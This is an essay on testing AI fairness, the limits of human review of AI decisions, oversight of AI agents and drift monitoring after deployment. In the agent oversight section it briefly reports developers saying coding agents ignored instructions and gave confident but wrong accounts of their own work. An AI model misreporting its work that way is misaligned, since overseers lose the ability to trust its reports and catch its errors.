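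A pass would have been weaker evidence than the failure was. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that no finite list of criteria can certify a model as fair, because two groups can always differ in some respect the list omits. Amsterdam's full-time parents are a small example of what a single target can miss.

### Does the number measure fairness?

A system can meet its threshold on a measure that has little to do with the harm the requirement is meant to prevent. Social scientists say a test has "construct validity" if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Amsterdam had a problem with this before it calculated any error rates. It trained the model on past investigations, and it admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to apply that label to foreigners, the recorded base rates would be wrong, and so would every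 other measure based on those labels.

The problem is worse for general-purpose language models, which developers usually test on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule). Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models in a similar order. Benchmarks of reasoning or knowledge generally did, but benchmarks of bias often did not, and some pairs had correlations around zero or negative. The models' rankings on one benchmark's gender questions were closer to their rankings on the same benchmark's race questions than to their rankings on another benchmark's gender questions. This suggests that a test's format can matter more than its subject.

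One widely used bias benchmark, BBQ, includes questions such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong?" The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks. A rising BBQ score may therefore mainly reflect better reasoning, yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model.

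Desai and colleagues add that weak agreement need not mean the benchmarks are bad, since "bias" may cover several different things. The trouble may instead lie in the first of the five steps. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) argues that researchers have neglected this step, concentrating on building tests rather than defining unfairness in the setting at hand. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found common weaknesses in construct validity, so the problem is not limited to fairness. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose separating arguments about the concept from arguments about the instrument, which would let people with no training in statistics take part in the first. A welfare office testing one tool on its own applicants has an easier job than a developer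 testing a chatbot for bias in general, because the office can say who gets hurt and how.

### Easier and harder values

Security can be written as a testable requirement relatively well. A tester can check whether they can break in, though someone still has to decide which attacks are worth defending against. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the first standard supporting the act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, was published on 18 November 2026. Accuracy on a defined task also works well as a testable requirement once people agree on a right answer, such as a biopsy result, and on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to raise a false alarm.

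Dignity is much harder to measure. A city can count wrongful home visits, but the count does not measure how humiliating each visit was, and few people would accept a rule that allowed 5% of applicants to be humiliated. Dignity is more naturally written as a prohibition that an inspector could check, such as a ban on home visits based on a risk score alone. A "meaningful explanation" is somewhere in between. The city could ask a sample of rejected applicants to state the reason for the decision and what they could do about it, and require that most of them answer correctly. That would test whether applicants understood the explanation, but not whether it was true.

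*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a European Commission method for EU-funded AI researchers. The method rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels. It avoids false precision by not using numeric scores, and it does not average across rights, so a low risk to privacy cannot cancel out a high risk to dignity. However, two assessors may well disagree about which level applies.

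### Should there be a common threshold?

Legislators can set a common standard for fairness even though values conflict. They choose between conflicting values all the time, and a rule for one kind of decision needs only one defensible choice. New York City's bias audits of hiring tools, for instance, use a common measure called the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. The fairness results partly support the opposing view, that conflicting values make a common standard impossible, because no standard can demand equality on every measure. Chouldechova herself calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Its legal meaning is also still unclear, according to a paper by Davis and Schwemer whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026).

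A second position is that a standard should fix the procedure and leave the thresholds to each sector. The European draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, which went out for public comment in October 2026, partly takes this approach. Napolitano (2026) explains in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* that the draft would require providers to identify the groups at risk, choose and justify a measure for each risk, and set their tolerances before testing. The last requirement would stop a provider from picking a flattering measure after seeing the results, as Amsterdam could have done with its first model. India's TEC standard follows a similar sequence, according to *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (2025).

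But the European draft leaves the tolerances to each provider rather than to a sector. The draft standard on risk management similarly requires criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to the scope statement in BSI's *BS EN 18228 AI Risk Management*. The bias draft only recommends testing a system's real-world outcomes, even though the problems with Amsterdam's reweighted model appeared only in the live pilot. Applicants would have no right to see the chosen measure or tolerance in advance. National equality bodies could ask for the documentation and request further tests, as *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024) advises, but they would need a reason to look.

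The third position is that a standard without thresholds is empty. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) criticises the Act for mentioning unfair bias without giving any metrics, and *It's complicated* (2025) warns that standardisation can create a false sense of safety. The position goes too far, since Amsterdam stopped its model without any common threshold. However, Amsterdam published its reasoning and was willing to abandon years of work. A less scrupulous provider could pass a standard without thresholds by declaring a tolerance of 30 points and documenting it thoroughly.

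The second position therefore holds up best, provided that someone other than the provider sets a minimum. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) proposes a formula for doing this, designed for robustness (whether a system keeps working when its inputs vary). The provider declares a performance level and the largest drop it will tolerate, and the system must meet the resulting threshold or a sector floor, whichever is higher. If a provider claims 95% and tolerates a drop of five points, its threshold is 90%, but a sector floor of 92% would override it. For fairness, the equivalent would be a ceiling on the gap between groups. The proposal would take its floor from a published benchmark or a harmonised standard, but neither can yet provide a limit for fairness, because the bias benchmarks give conflicting results and the draft standard leaves the number blank.

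## Does human oversight catch the errors AI makes?

Legislators who don't specify a threshold usually rely on a person to catch the errors that get through. The AI Act assigns this job to the overseers of high-risk systems, and UNMC assigns it to a "qualified human". Researchers have repeatedly tested people in this role and found that they catch some errors but miss many, and that they also replace some correct AI decisions with wrong ones.

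### What an overseer needs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Under this definition, a reviewer who opens and logs every case but does not reduce harm is not providing effective oversight.

The framework divides oversight into three layers. In *real-time* oversight, for example, a radiologist corrects an error in an AI-written report on one patient. *Systemic* oversight covers many cases at once, as when a developer notices that a model is getting worse and retrains it. *Compliance* oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer orders retraining based on patients' reports. Policies tend to focus on real-time oversight, but some failures are almost impossible to detect from a single case. For example, a recruiter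 reviewing one woman's rejection cannot tell whether the tool rejects too many women.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an individual overseer. The overseer must have the power to intervene, know enough to recognise a risk, be in control of themselves (not exhausted or drunk, for instance) and want to do the job properly. The organisation must provide other things, including enough time and a clear division of duties. Gaube and colleagues, who build on Sterz and colleagues' work, worked through a hiring example and found a risk that two formally designated overseers would each leave the work to the other.

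Faas and colleagues gave 12 people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an AI system makes yes-or-no decisions and a person reviews all of them. Three numbers determine how many errors remain:

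- *e* is the AI's error rate.
- *d* is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer catches.
- *f* is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides.

Final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term is the number of errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the number the reviewer adds. If the AI makes 10,000 decisions with an error rate of 5%, 500 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 40% of these leaves 300. If the reviewer also overrides 3% of the 9,500 correct decisions, that adds 285 new errors, for a total of 585, which is 85 more than with no review. If the reviewer overrides only 1% of the correct decisions, the total is 395.

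Review breaks even when the errors it removes equal the errors it adds, so that ed = (1 − e)f. Solving for f gives:

f = ed / (1 − e) = (0.05 × 0.4) / 0.95 ≈ 2.1%

A reviewer who wrongly overrides about one correct decision in 47 therefore adds as many errors as they remove. This break-even rate falls as the AI improves. The table shows the effect over 10,000 decisions if reviewers catch 40% of errors and wrongly override 2% of correct outputs, regardless of the AI's error rate.

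| AI's error rate | Errors without review | Errors with review | Break-even value of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,360 | 10% |
| 5% | 500 | 490 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 258 | 0.4% |

These reviewers remove errors when the tool is poor, make almost no difference when it is decent, and add errors when it is very good. An organisation that upgrades its AI but keeps the old review process may end up with more errors than the new tool makes alone.

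The formula treats all errors as equally bad, and they often aren't. If the 200 errors the reviewer catches are all cases of sepsis that the tool missed, and the 285 new errors are all unnecessary courses of antibiotics, most doctors would accept the trade. The formula also assumes that a reviewer who spots a wrong answer replaces it with the right one, which is automatic for a yes-or-no decision but not for a diagnosis.

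Telling reviewers to be more suspicious will tend to raise both d and f. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers cues until the evidence seems sufficient to act. A person who acts on less evidence catches more errors but also overrides more correct outputs. To raise d without raising f, reviewers need better information, more skill or more time.

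Few studies measure both how often people disagree with an AI's errors and how often they disagree with its correct answers. *EduPanel* (2026) measured both for an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts disagreed with 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and with 10% of the AI's correct ratings. If they had overridden every rating they disagreed with, they would have reduced the number of errors if the AI's error rate was above about 18.5% and increased it if the rate was lower. At an error rate of 5%, they would have turned 500 errors in 10,000 ratings into 1,230. This is only a rough illustration, because the ratings were not yes-or-no decisions. The experts also revised their own ratings about as often after seeing a wrong AI rating (21% of the time) as after seeing a correct one (17%).

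About a quarter of the AI ratings in that experiment were planted errors, so the same experts would have looked useful there. Other experiments use similar or higher error rates so that there are enough errors to measure. These high rates probably make human review look better than it is. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, so d may well be lower where errors are rare.

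### Doctors with wrong advice

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two working together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to do better than people alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, as the formula would suggest. Nearly all the systems tested were older than today's language models. Much of the research since has focused on language models, and on what people do when the AI's advice is wrong.

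The most striking figures still come from an earlier mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists were then wrong more often than right. The researchers simulated the AI, and few hospitals would keep a tool with that error rate, so the figures are a poor guide to how often AI misleads radiologists in practice.

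General training in AI does not reliably protect doctors either. In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

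Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases where they were planted, the drop on those cases was about twice the average. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

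However, the trial may show the effect of bad information rather than automation bias. Doctors who consulted a textbook full of errors would presumably also do worse, and that wouldn't show a bias towards textbooks. The trial had no group that received the same errors from a human colleague. It also had no group that worked without AI, so some of the gap may exist because good advice helped the first group.

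*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below an unaided baseline. The study doesn't show whether participants deferred to the AI because it was a machine or trusted it as they would any other source. The difference matters for choosing a remedy, since a warning about automation bias will not help a doctor who has no other information. It matters less for judging oversight, because an overseer's job is to stop bad information from reaching the patient, and many of the participants did not stop it.

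Doctors may be less suggestible in their own clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real consultations. If doctors had been adopting the chatbot's assessments, their notes should have differed from those of doctors who worked without it. A classifier could not tell the notes apart much better than chance, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This is decent evidence that doctors did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but it does not show what share of the chatbot's mistakes they noticed.

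### Recruiters and lenders who ignored the AI

Overseers can also fail by trusting the AI too little. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in Italy and Germany in 2023. The team recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants", who did timed sums and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The team then trained AI models to predict how well each applicant would do.

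The researchers then showed 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking 12 pairs of applicants each and asked them to choose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. 460 decided alone, and 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The other 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the tool might lead them to discriminate.

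The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the nationality gap. With the discriminatory AI, their choices disadvantaged both women and Italians. Human oversight failed to block the bias the researchers had warned about.

The professionals often overrode the AI, though, partly to suit their own preferences. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, not much more often than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from a machine, and not automation bias. Despite the frequent overrides, the tool's bias still affected the results.

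This raises doubts about the AI Act's requirement that providers help overseers remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that this is the only psychological bias the Act names, even though overseers are probably prone to others, including algorithm aversion. The duty also falls on the provider, while the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. The Joint Research Centre's experiment did not test the Act's approach directly, because its warning was about discrimination, but it gives little reason to expect much from awareness alone.

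Arithmetic is a poor proxy for a real job, and some participants questioned the choice of applicant characteristics. Interviews with 13 participants suggest that human oversight might work no better in real workplaces. They saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

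### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies and drew on earlier evidence of this kind to argue that they share a flaw. Governments require human oversight because an algorithm may be wrong or unfair, but people cannot reliably do what the policies ask, so the algorithm's faults remain. The requirement still makes the algorithm look safe, which lets agencies adopt tools they would otherwise struggle to justify. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the caseworker who approved the output instead of on the people who built or bought the system.

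Gaube and colleagues are much more hopeful about oversight, but they accept much of this. They warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for harm they cannot prevent, and that overseers can become scapegoats.

Whether an oversight rule helps depends largely on what an agency would do without it, which experiments on reviewers cannot show because they take the tool's use as given. If the agency would use the flawed tool anyway, a mediocre reviewer may be better than none, as long as the reviewer's wrongful overrides stay below the break-even rate. If the promise of a reviewer persuades a city council to approve the tool, the rule can do harm even though the reviewer catches some errors. The US memorandum M-25-21 prevents one version of this problem, because human review does not exempt a system from being classed as high-impact.

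### Can better design rescue it?

One reply to Green is that organisations should redesign the reviewer's task before giving up on reviewers. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning on 72 physicians trained in AI. As in the earlier trial, there were six cases, and ChatGPT's advice contained deliberate errors in three. The warning, shown to half of the physicians, gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw the warning scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the advice (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

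This result is encouraging, although the interval runs from a trivial benefit to one nearly as large as the harm in the first trial. The physicians saw both parts of the warning together, so the trial cannot show which part helped. If the traffic light helped, the other models did much of the detecting and the physicians acted on it. That could work well in practice, but the test was probably easy because the researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's advice, and there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same ones. When several models naturally make the same mistake, a green light could make doctors more confident in a wrong answer.

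Explanations are a more common remedy, but the evidence for them is weaker. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes an experiment in which laypeople and primary care physicians judged images of skin lesions. When the AI was wrong, laypeople's accuracy fell by 14.6% if they saw only its answer and by 21.1% if they also saw a written explanation. Physicians were better at resisting bad explanations. They were not significantly more accurate with explanations than with the answer alone, though their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right.

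Spitzer, Hendriks, Rudolph and colleagues found in *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* that step-by-step reasoning from an LLM helped radiologists most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow a wrong suggestion. Doctors are used to such lists, so a hospital that picked a format for its familiarity would have ended up with the worse one.

The case for more training remains largely untested. Both groups in Qazi's first trial had taken the course, so the trial measured how wrong advice affects trained doctors, not whether training helps. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. This seems more promising than another awareness course, because reviewers can't improve if they never find out which of their overrides were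 mistakes. Training also has to make up for lost practice. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI do less of the work themselves, and so may become worse at spotting the AI's errors.

### Checking fewer cases properly

Organisations could also review a random sample instead of every decision. Reviewers with 500 hours for 10,000 decisions have three minutes per case, but they would have half an hour per case if they sampled 1,000. At an error rate of 5%, they would find at most about 50 of the 500 errors, so sampling is a poor direct safeguard. But they would learn the AI's error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, and the organisation could then fix or withdraw the tool. Random sampling is therefore mainly a form of systemic oversight. To catch more errors directly, reviewers have to target the riskiest cases, which requires some idea of where the errors are.

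*Counting the Bandages* (2026) works out when a full check saves more time than it takes. In the study, an AI model reviewed financial briefs drafted by another AI, each containing nine figures. The researchers assumed that looking up a figure takes three minutes and that a missed error wastes ten hours, so checking all nine figures took 27 minutes and saved time overall only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. The reviewer caught 32% of errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The time calculation also applies to human reviewers, but the detection rates come from one AI model and may not.

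Having people review only the cases that an AI flags is risky. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments under SNAP, the US food assistance programme. In the simulation, 17 jurisdictions meet the target for payment errors if staff review only flagged cases and correct 60% of the real errors among them. That number rises to 21 if staff correct all of those errors, and to 24 if they still correct only 60% but also carry out ordinary reviews of other cases.

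### Proof before reliance

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the case. This is the best of the replies because agencies could still rely on oversight that works, but could no longer assume that any oversight will do. An organisation would measure d and f for its own reviewers under their normal caseload, for instance by planting known errors among real cases.

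The share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly override, f, is the harder of the two to measure. At the break-even rate of 2.1%, reviewers would wrongly override about 21 of 1,000 correct outputs, but the count could easily be 12 or 30 by chance. A small employer may not process enough cases in a year to tell whether review helps or harms. Several hospitals using the same tool could pool their results, although a pooled figure would hide a hospital whose reviewers were unusually rushed.

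Laux and Ruschemeier raise the deeper problem that the right answer to many decisions is difficult or impossible to establish. An employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. The researchers in Italy and Germany knew how their applicants performed only because the applicants had already done the sums. Where nobody can tell a good override from a bad one, an organisation may still have reasons to keep a person involved, such as giving applicants someone to talk to, but it should not count that person's review as protection against error.

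### When an AI agent takes hundreds of actions

The formula so far assumes one output and one review. But AI agents plan a task and carry it out through a series of actions, such as editing files or sending payments. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions to complete a task and gets 0.5% of them wrong. If the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one. If a person checks every action and catches 40% of the errors, the chance that at least one gets through is 45%. At 30 seconds per action, the checking takes 100 minutes. If the person also blocks 1% of correct actions, they interrupt the agent needlessly about twice per task.

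Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use software agents at work. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the task with it, watching it work and reviewing the result. They rarely watched it work. They put most of their effort into planning and review, partly because an agent was hard to correct once it had gone wrong. One developer found it easier to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

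Review was difficult because the agents produced so much code and the developers had not written it themselves. Each time they asked for a correction, they also had to check the whole thing again, since the agent might have changed something else. They used four shortcuts:

- If the agent's plan looked good, they assumed that it had followed the plan.
- If the code passed its tests, they assumed that it was correct.
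- They skimmed the output for anything that looked odd.
- In areas they didn't know, they trusted the agent.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair, but some are safer than others. Relying on tests is reasonable if a person has checked that the tests cover what matters. Relying on the plan is harder to defend, because developers in the same study complained that agents ignored instructions and gave confident but wrong accounts of their own work. Trusting agents in unfamiliar areas is even harder to defend. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". This would be logged as a complete review, but the developer lacked the knowledge that Sterz and colleagues treat as a condition of effective oversight.

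Other developers were stricter. One read and approved every line of code for serious work, because colleagues relied on them to know exactly what it did. Several let agents work freely only on prototypes.

The study did not measure how many errors the developers missed. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all the interviews took place in July and August 2025. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which made it easier to skip watching them. That reason is weakening as models become able to complete longer tasks. Breeden (2026) says in *Agents of change* that by 2024 the length of software task the latest models could complete was doubling about every four months. Reviewers who already skimmed the results of short tasks are unlikely to be more thorough with long ones.

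### Financial regulators' doubts

In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a European Central Bank conference that a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic", as Seers (2026) reported for Reuters. A "human in the loop" is a person who must review or approve what a system does. In the same speech, Breeden suggested that agents might need their own rules, though the Bank had insisted for years that existing ones were enough.

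Banks and insurers at roundtables in late 2025 said that AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop, according to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026). Several wanted risk management to put more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. Most did not yet see a need for detailed AI rules. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) report that members also expected human review to come under increasing strain as firms adopt agents.

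British regulators have not settled on a response. The Financial Conduct Authority's Mills Review found the existing framework broadly fit for purpose for now and proposed no special AI rulebook, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026). The law firm also asks what happens when the human in the loop disappears. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, have suggested that keeping overall accountability is more important than keeping a human in the loop. The Financial Conduct Authority's chief executive likewise said that accountability for outcomes must remain clear, according to the law firm Burges Salmon (2026).

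These are opinions about what is feasible, and none includes an error rate. Some also come from firms that would save money by employing fewer reviewers. However, the volume of actions supports these opinions, at least for agents that take thousands of small actions a day. Accountability is a weaker substitute for review than it sounds. A named executive who could lose a bonus or a licence has a good reason to look for errors but still needs a way to find them, and approving actions one at a time will not provide it.

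## Can monitoring detect failures after an AI system is in use?

Monitoring means measuring a system's inputs, outputs and results after an organisation puts it into use. An executive responsible for thousands of automated decisions a day can use the totals to find failures that no reviewer would spot in a single case, such as a tool becoming less accurate after a hospital replaces a scanner. How soon these failures can be detected depends mostly on how soon someone learns the correct answers.

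### What there is to measure

A hospital that monitors its sepsis tool has four kinds of information:

- Inputs, such as patients' ages, temperatures and blood results.
- Outputs, such as how many patients the tool flags and how often staff override it. The logs that hold this information also serve as evidence in an audit.
- Outcomes, meaning which patients turned out to have sepsis.
- Complaints from staff and patients.

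Inputs and outputs are easy to collect and available almost immediately. Outcomes are the best evidence of whether the tool is right, but they arrive last. Complaints come in irregularly, though they may be the only sign of a problem that nobody thought to measure.

An AI system can fail without making a wrong prediction. In comments to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American College of Radiology recommended tracking scans that never reach the right model and results that arrive late, and it treated both as matters for root-cause analysis (ACR, 2025). Accuracy figures cover only the cases a tool has processed, so they can be high even when some patients get no AI reading.

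A measurement helps only if somebody acts on it. Suppose the share of patients whom the sepsis tool flags falls from 8% to 5% in a week. The hospital has to find out whether fewer patients are sick or the laboratory has changed its units. Someone with authority then has to decide whether to keep, restrict or suspend the tool, and the hospital has to measure again after the correction. ACR describes much the same process: notify the vendor, run targeted audits to confirm the cause, suspend use if patients are at risk, and evaluate the repaired tool before restoring it fully. UNMC's policy sets no deadline for the final decision, so a committee could take months to act on a correct signal.

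### Changed patients and changed answers

Drift is a change over time that can make a model perform worse. The inputs can change, as when a hospital starts to admit older patients, or the relation between inputs and right answers can change, as when a new infection makes a mild fever more dangerous.

A common measure of the first kind is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst sorts cases into bins, such as age bands, and compares each bin's share of current cases (a) with its share in a reference period (e):

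PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

If half the patients used to be over 65 and 60% are now, the index is:

(0.6 − 0.5) × ln(0.6 / 0.5) + (0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4 / 0.5) ≈ 0.018 + 0.022 ≈ 0.04

By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 is stable. With two equal bins, the split would have to move from 50/50 to about 66/34 to exceed 0.1.

The formula doesn't include the correct answers, so it can't detect a change in them. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients a month, 500 with high readings on a blood test and 500 with low ones. In January, 10 of the patients with low readings have sepsis, and the tool misses them all. By June, a new infection that produces low readings has raised that number to 40, and the tool misses all 40. The index is still exactly zero because the split between high and low readings is still 50/50, and the tool flags the same number of patients because its inputs haven't changed.

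The index can also rise when nothing is wrong, for example when patients are older than before but the tool is equally accurate at every age. Other measures have the same limitation, but they respond differently to a shift. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) summarises tests by Lewis and colleagues in which one measure gave earlier warnings while another built up steadier evidence of lasting decline. An organisation therefore has to choose and calibrate its measure for the system it runs.

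### Waiting for the right answers

Detecting a change in the error rate itself takes labelled cases, meaning cases for which somebody has established the right answer. Suppose the sepsis tool's error rate for one group of patients rises from 5% to 8%. The hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, and will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The standard formula for the number of labelled cases it needs, both before and after the change, is:

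n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

= 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,055

The hospital may already have the first batch from testing before launch. If the group produces five labelled cases a day, collecting the second batch takes seven months. By then the tool will have made about 32 more errors in those cases than at the old rate, and the test still has a one-in-five chance of missing the change.

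| Rise in error rate | Labelled cases needed in each batch | Time for the second batch at five a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 6% | 8,146 | 4.5 years |
| 5% to 8% | 1,055 | 7 months |
| 5% to 10% | 431 | just under 3 months |
| 5% to 15% | 137 | 4 weeks |

Monitoring at one hospital is therefore good at catching a collapse in performance but poor at catching a modest decline, especially in a small group. A phishing detector that Nirujan and colleagues describe flagged drift within 18 seconds while handling 2,300 requests a second. It could do this because it measured changes in its data and in how the model used them, without waiting for anyone to establish the right answers.

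The delay is longer still when labels come late. A bank, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

A harder problem is that acting on the tool's predictions can change the labels. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would have developed sepsis, and early treatment prevents 30 of those cases. The records then show 10 sepsis cases among the 100 flagged patients, so the tool appears to have been right about 10% of them rather than 40%. Nirujan and colleagues point out that leaving some flagged patients untreated would solve this problem, but that ethics or regulation may rule it out.

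The distortion can also make the tool look more accurate than it is, because researchers often define sepsis partly by what doctors do. For example, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, required signs of organ dysfunction together with a body fluid culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to order the culture and the antibiotics makes the patient more likely to count as a case. In their study, sepsis rates stayed in line with historical ones after the new tool went live, which suggests that neither effect was large there, or that the two roughly cancelled out.

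### Too many alarms

Tracking more measures and lowering the threshold for an alert can speed up detection, but it also causes more false alarms. A hospital that tests 20 separate patient groups every month at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in a month when nothing has changed. Drift measures are also noisy in small samples. With ten equal bins and 100 cases in each period, chance alone produces an average population stability index (PSI) of nearly 0.2, well above the usual threshold for stability.

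In a study of monitoring in practice that Nirujan and colleagues cover, Leest and colleagues found that badly calibrated systems produce many alerts with little guidance on which ones matter. Some teams then ignore the monitor or switch it off. Raising the threshold makes alerts more credible but delays real ones. Better diagnosis might ease this trade-off, because an alert that identifies a broken data feed is much easier to act on than one that shows only that a distribution has moved. Leest and colleagues also propose mapping the causal links between a system's parts, so that an engineer can trace a shift to a broken feed or a real change in the population.

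### Many prototypes, few long trials

Engineers have designed plenty of monitoring tools but published much less evidence of how they perform over years of ordinary use. For a review published in November 2026, Nirujan and colleagues searched six databases for studies that put responsible AI into working systems. They kept 29 of the 2,590 records they found and added 15 studies by following citations and checking conference programmes. Many of the 44 studies proposed architectures or prototypes, but few tested them in realistic production settings or over a long period.

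The 44 studies also contained relatively little on human responsibility. Many covered the need for people to review the system, but fewer provided a concrete way to assign that job or evaluate how people did it. This is the weak point of the monitoring loop, because a drifting tool will stay in use unless someone has authorized the drift detector, or a person watching it, to suspend the tool.

One study of 85 open-source projects that used software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation found that developers logged training metrics and system performance but rarely kept fairness measures or results for subgroups. Another study, of 53,925 open-source repositories, found that tools for tracking experiments were far more common than tools for monitoring drift. Open-source code is an imperfect guide to practice in hospitals and banks, which may monitor their systems privately.

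The review's boundaries are also unclear. When its two screeners read full papers, their agreement on which to include was only 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They settled disagreements by discussion, but another team might have chosen a rather different set of 44 papers. The shortage of long production trials is probably still real, because the screeners gave priority to studies with practical detail.

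### A registry across hospitals

Pooling cases across hospitals is one way to get a large enough sample. Twenty hospitals that each produced five labelled cases a day would collect 1,055 in 11 days. The American College of Radiology launched a registry on this principle in November 2024. The college's *Assess-AI Will Help Ensure the Effective Performance of AI Technology* (2024) describes the registry as the first of its kind.

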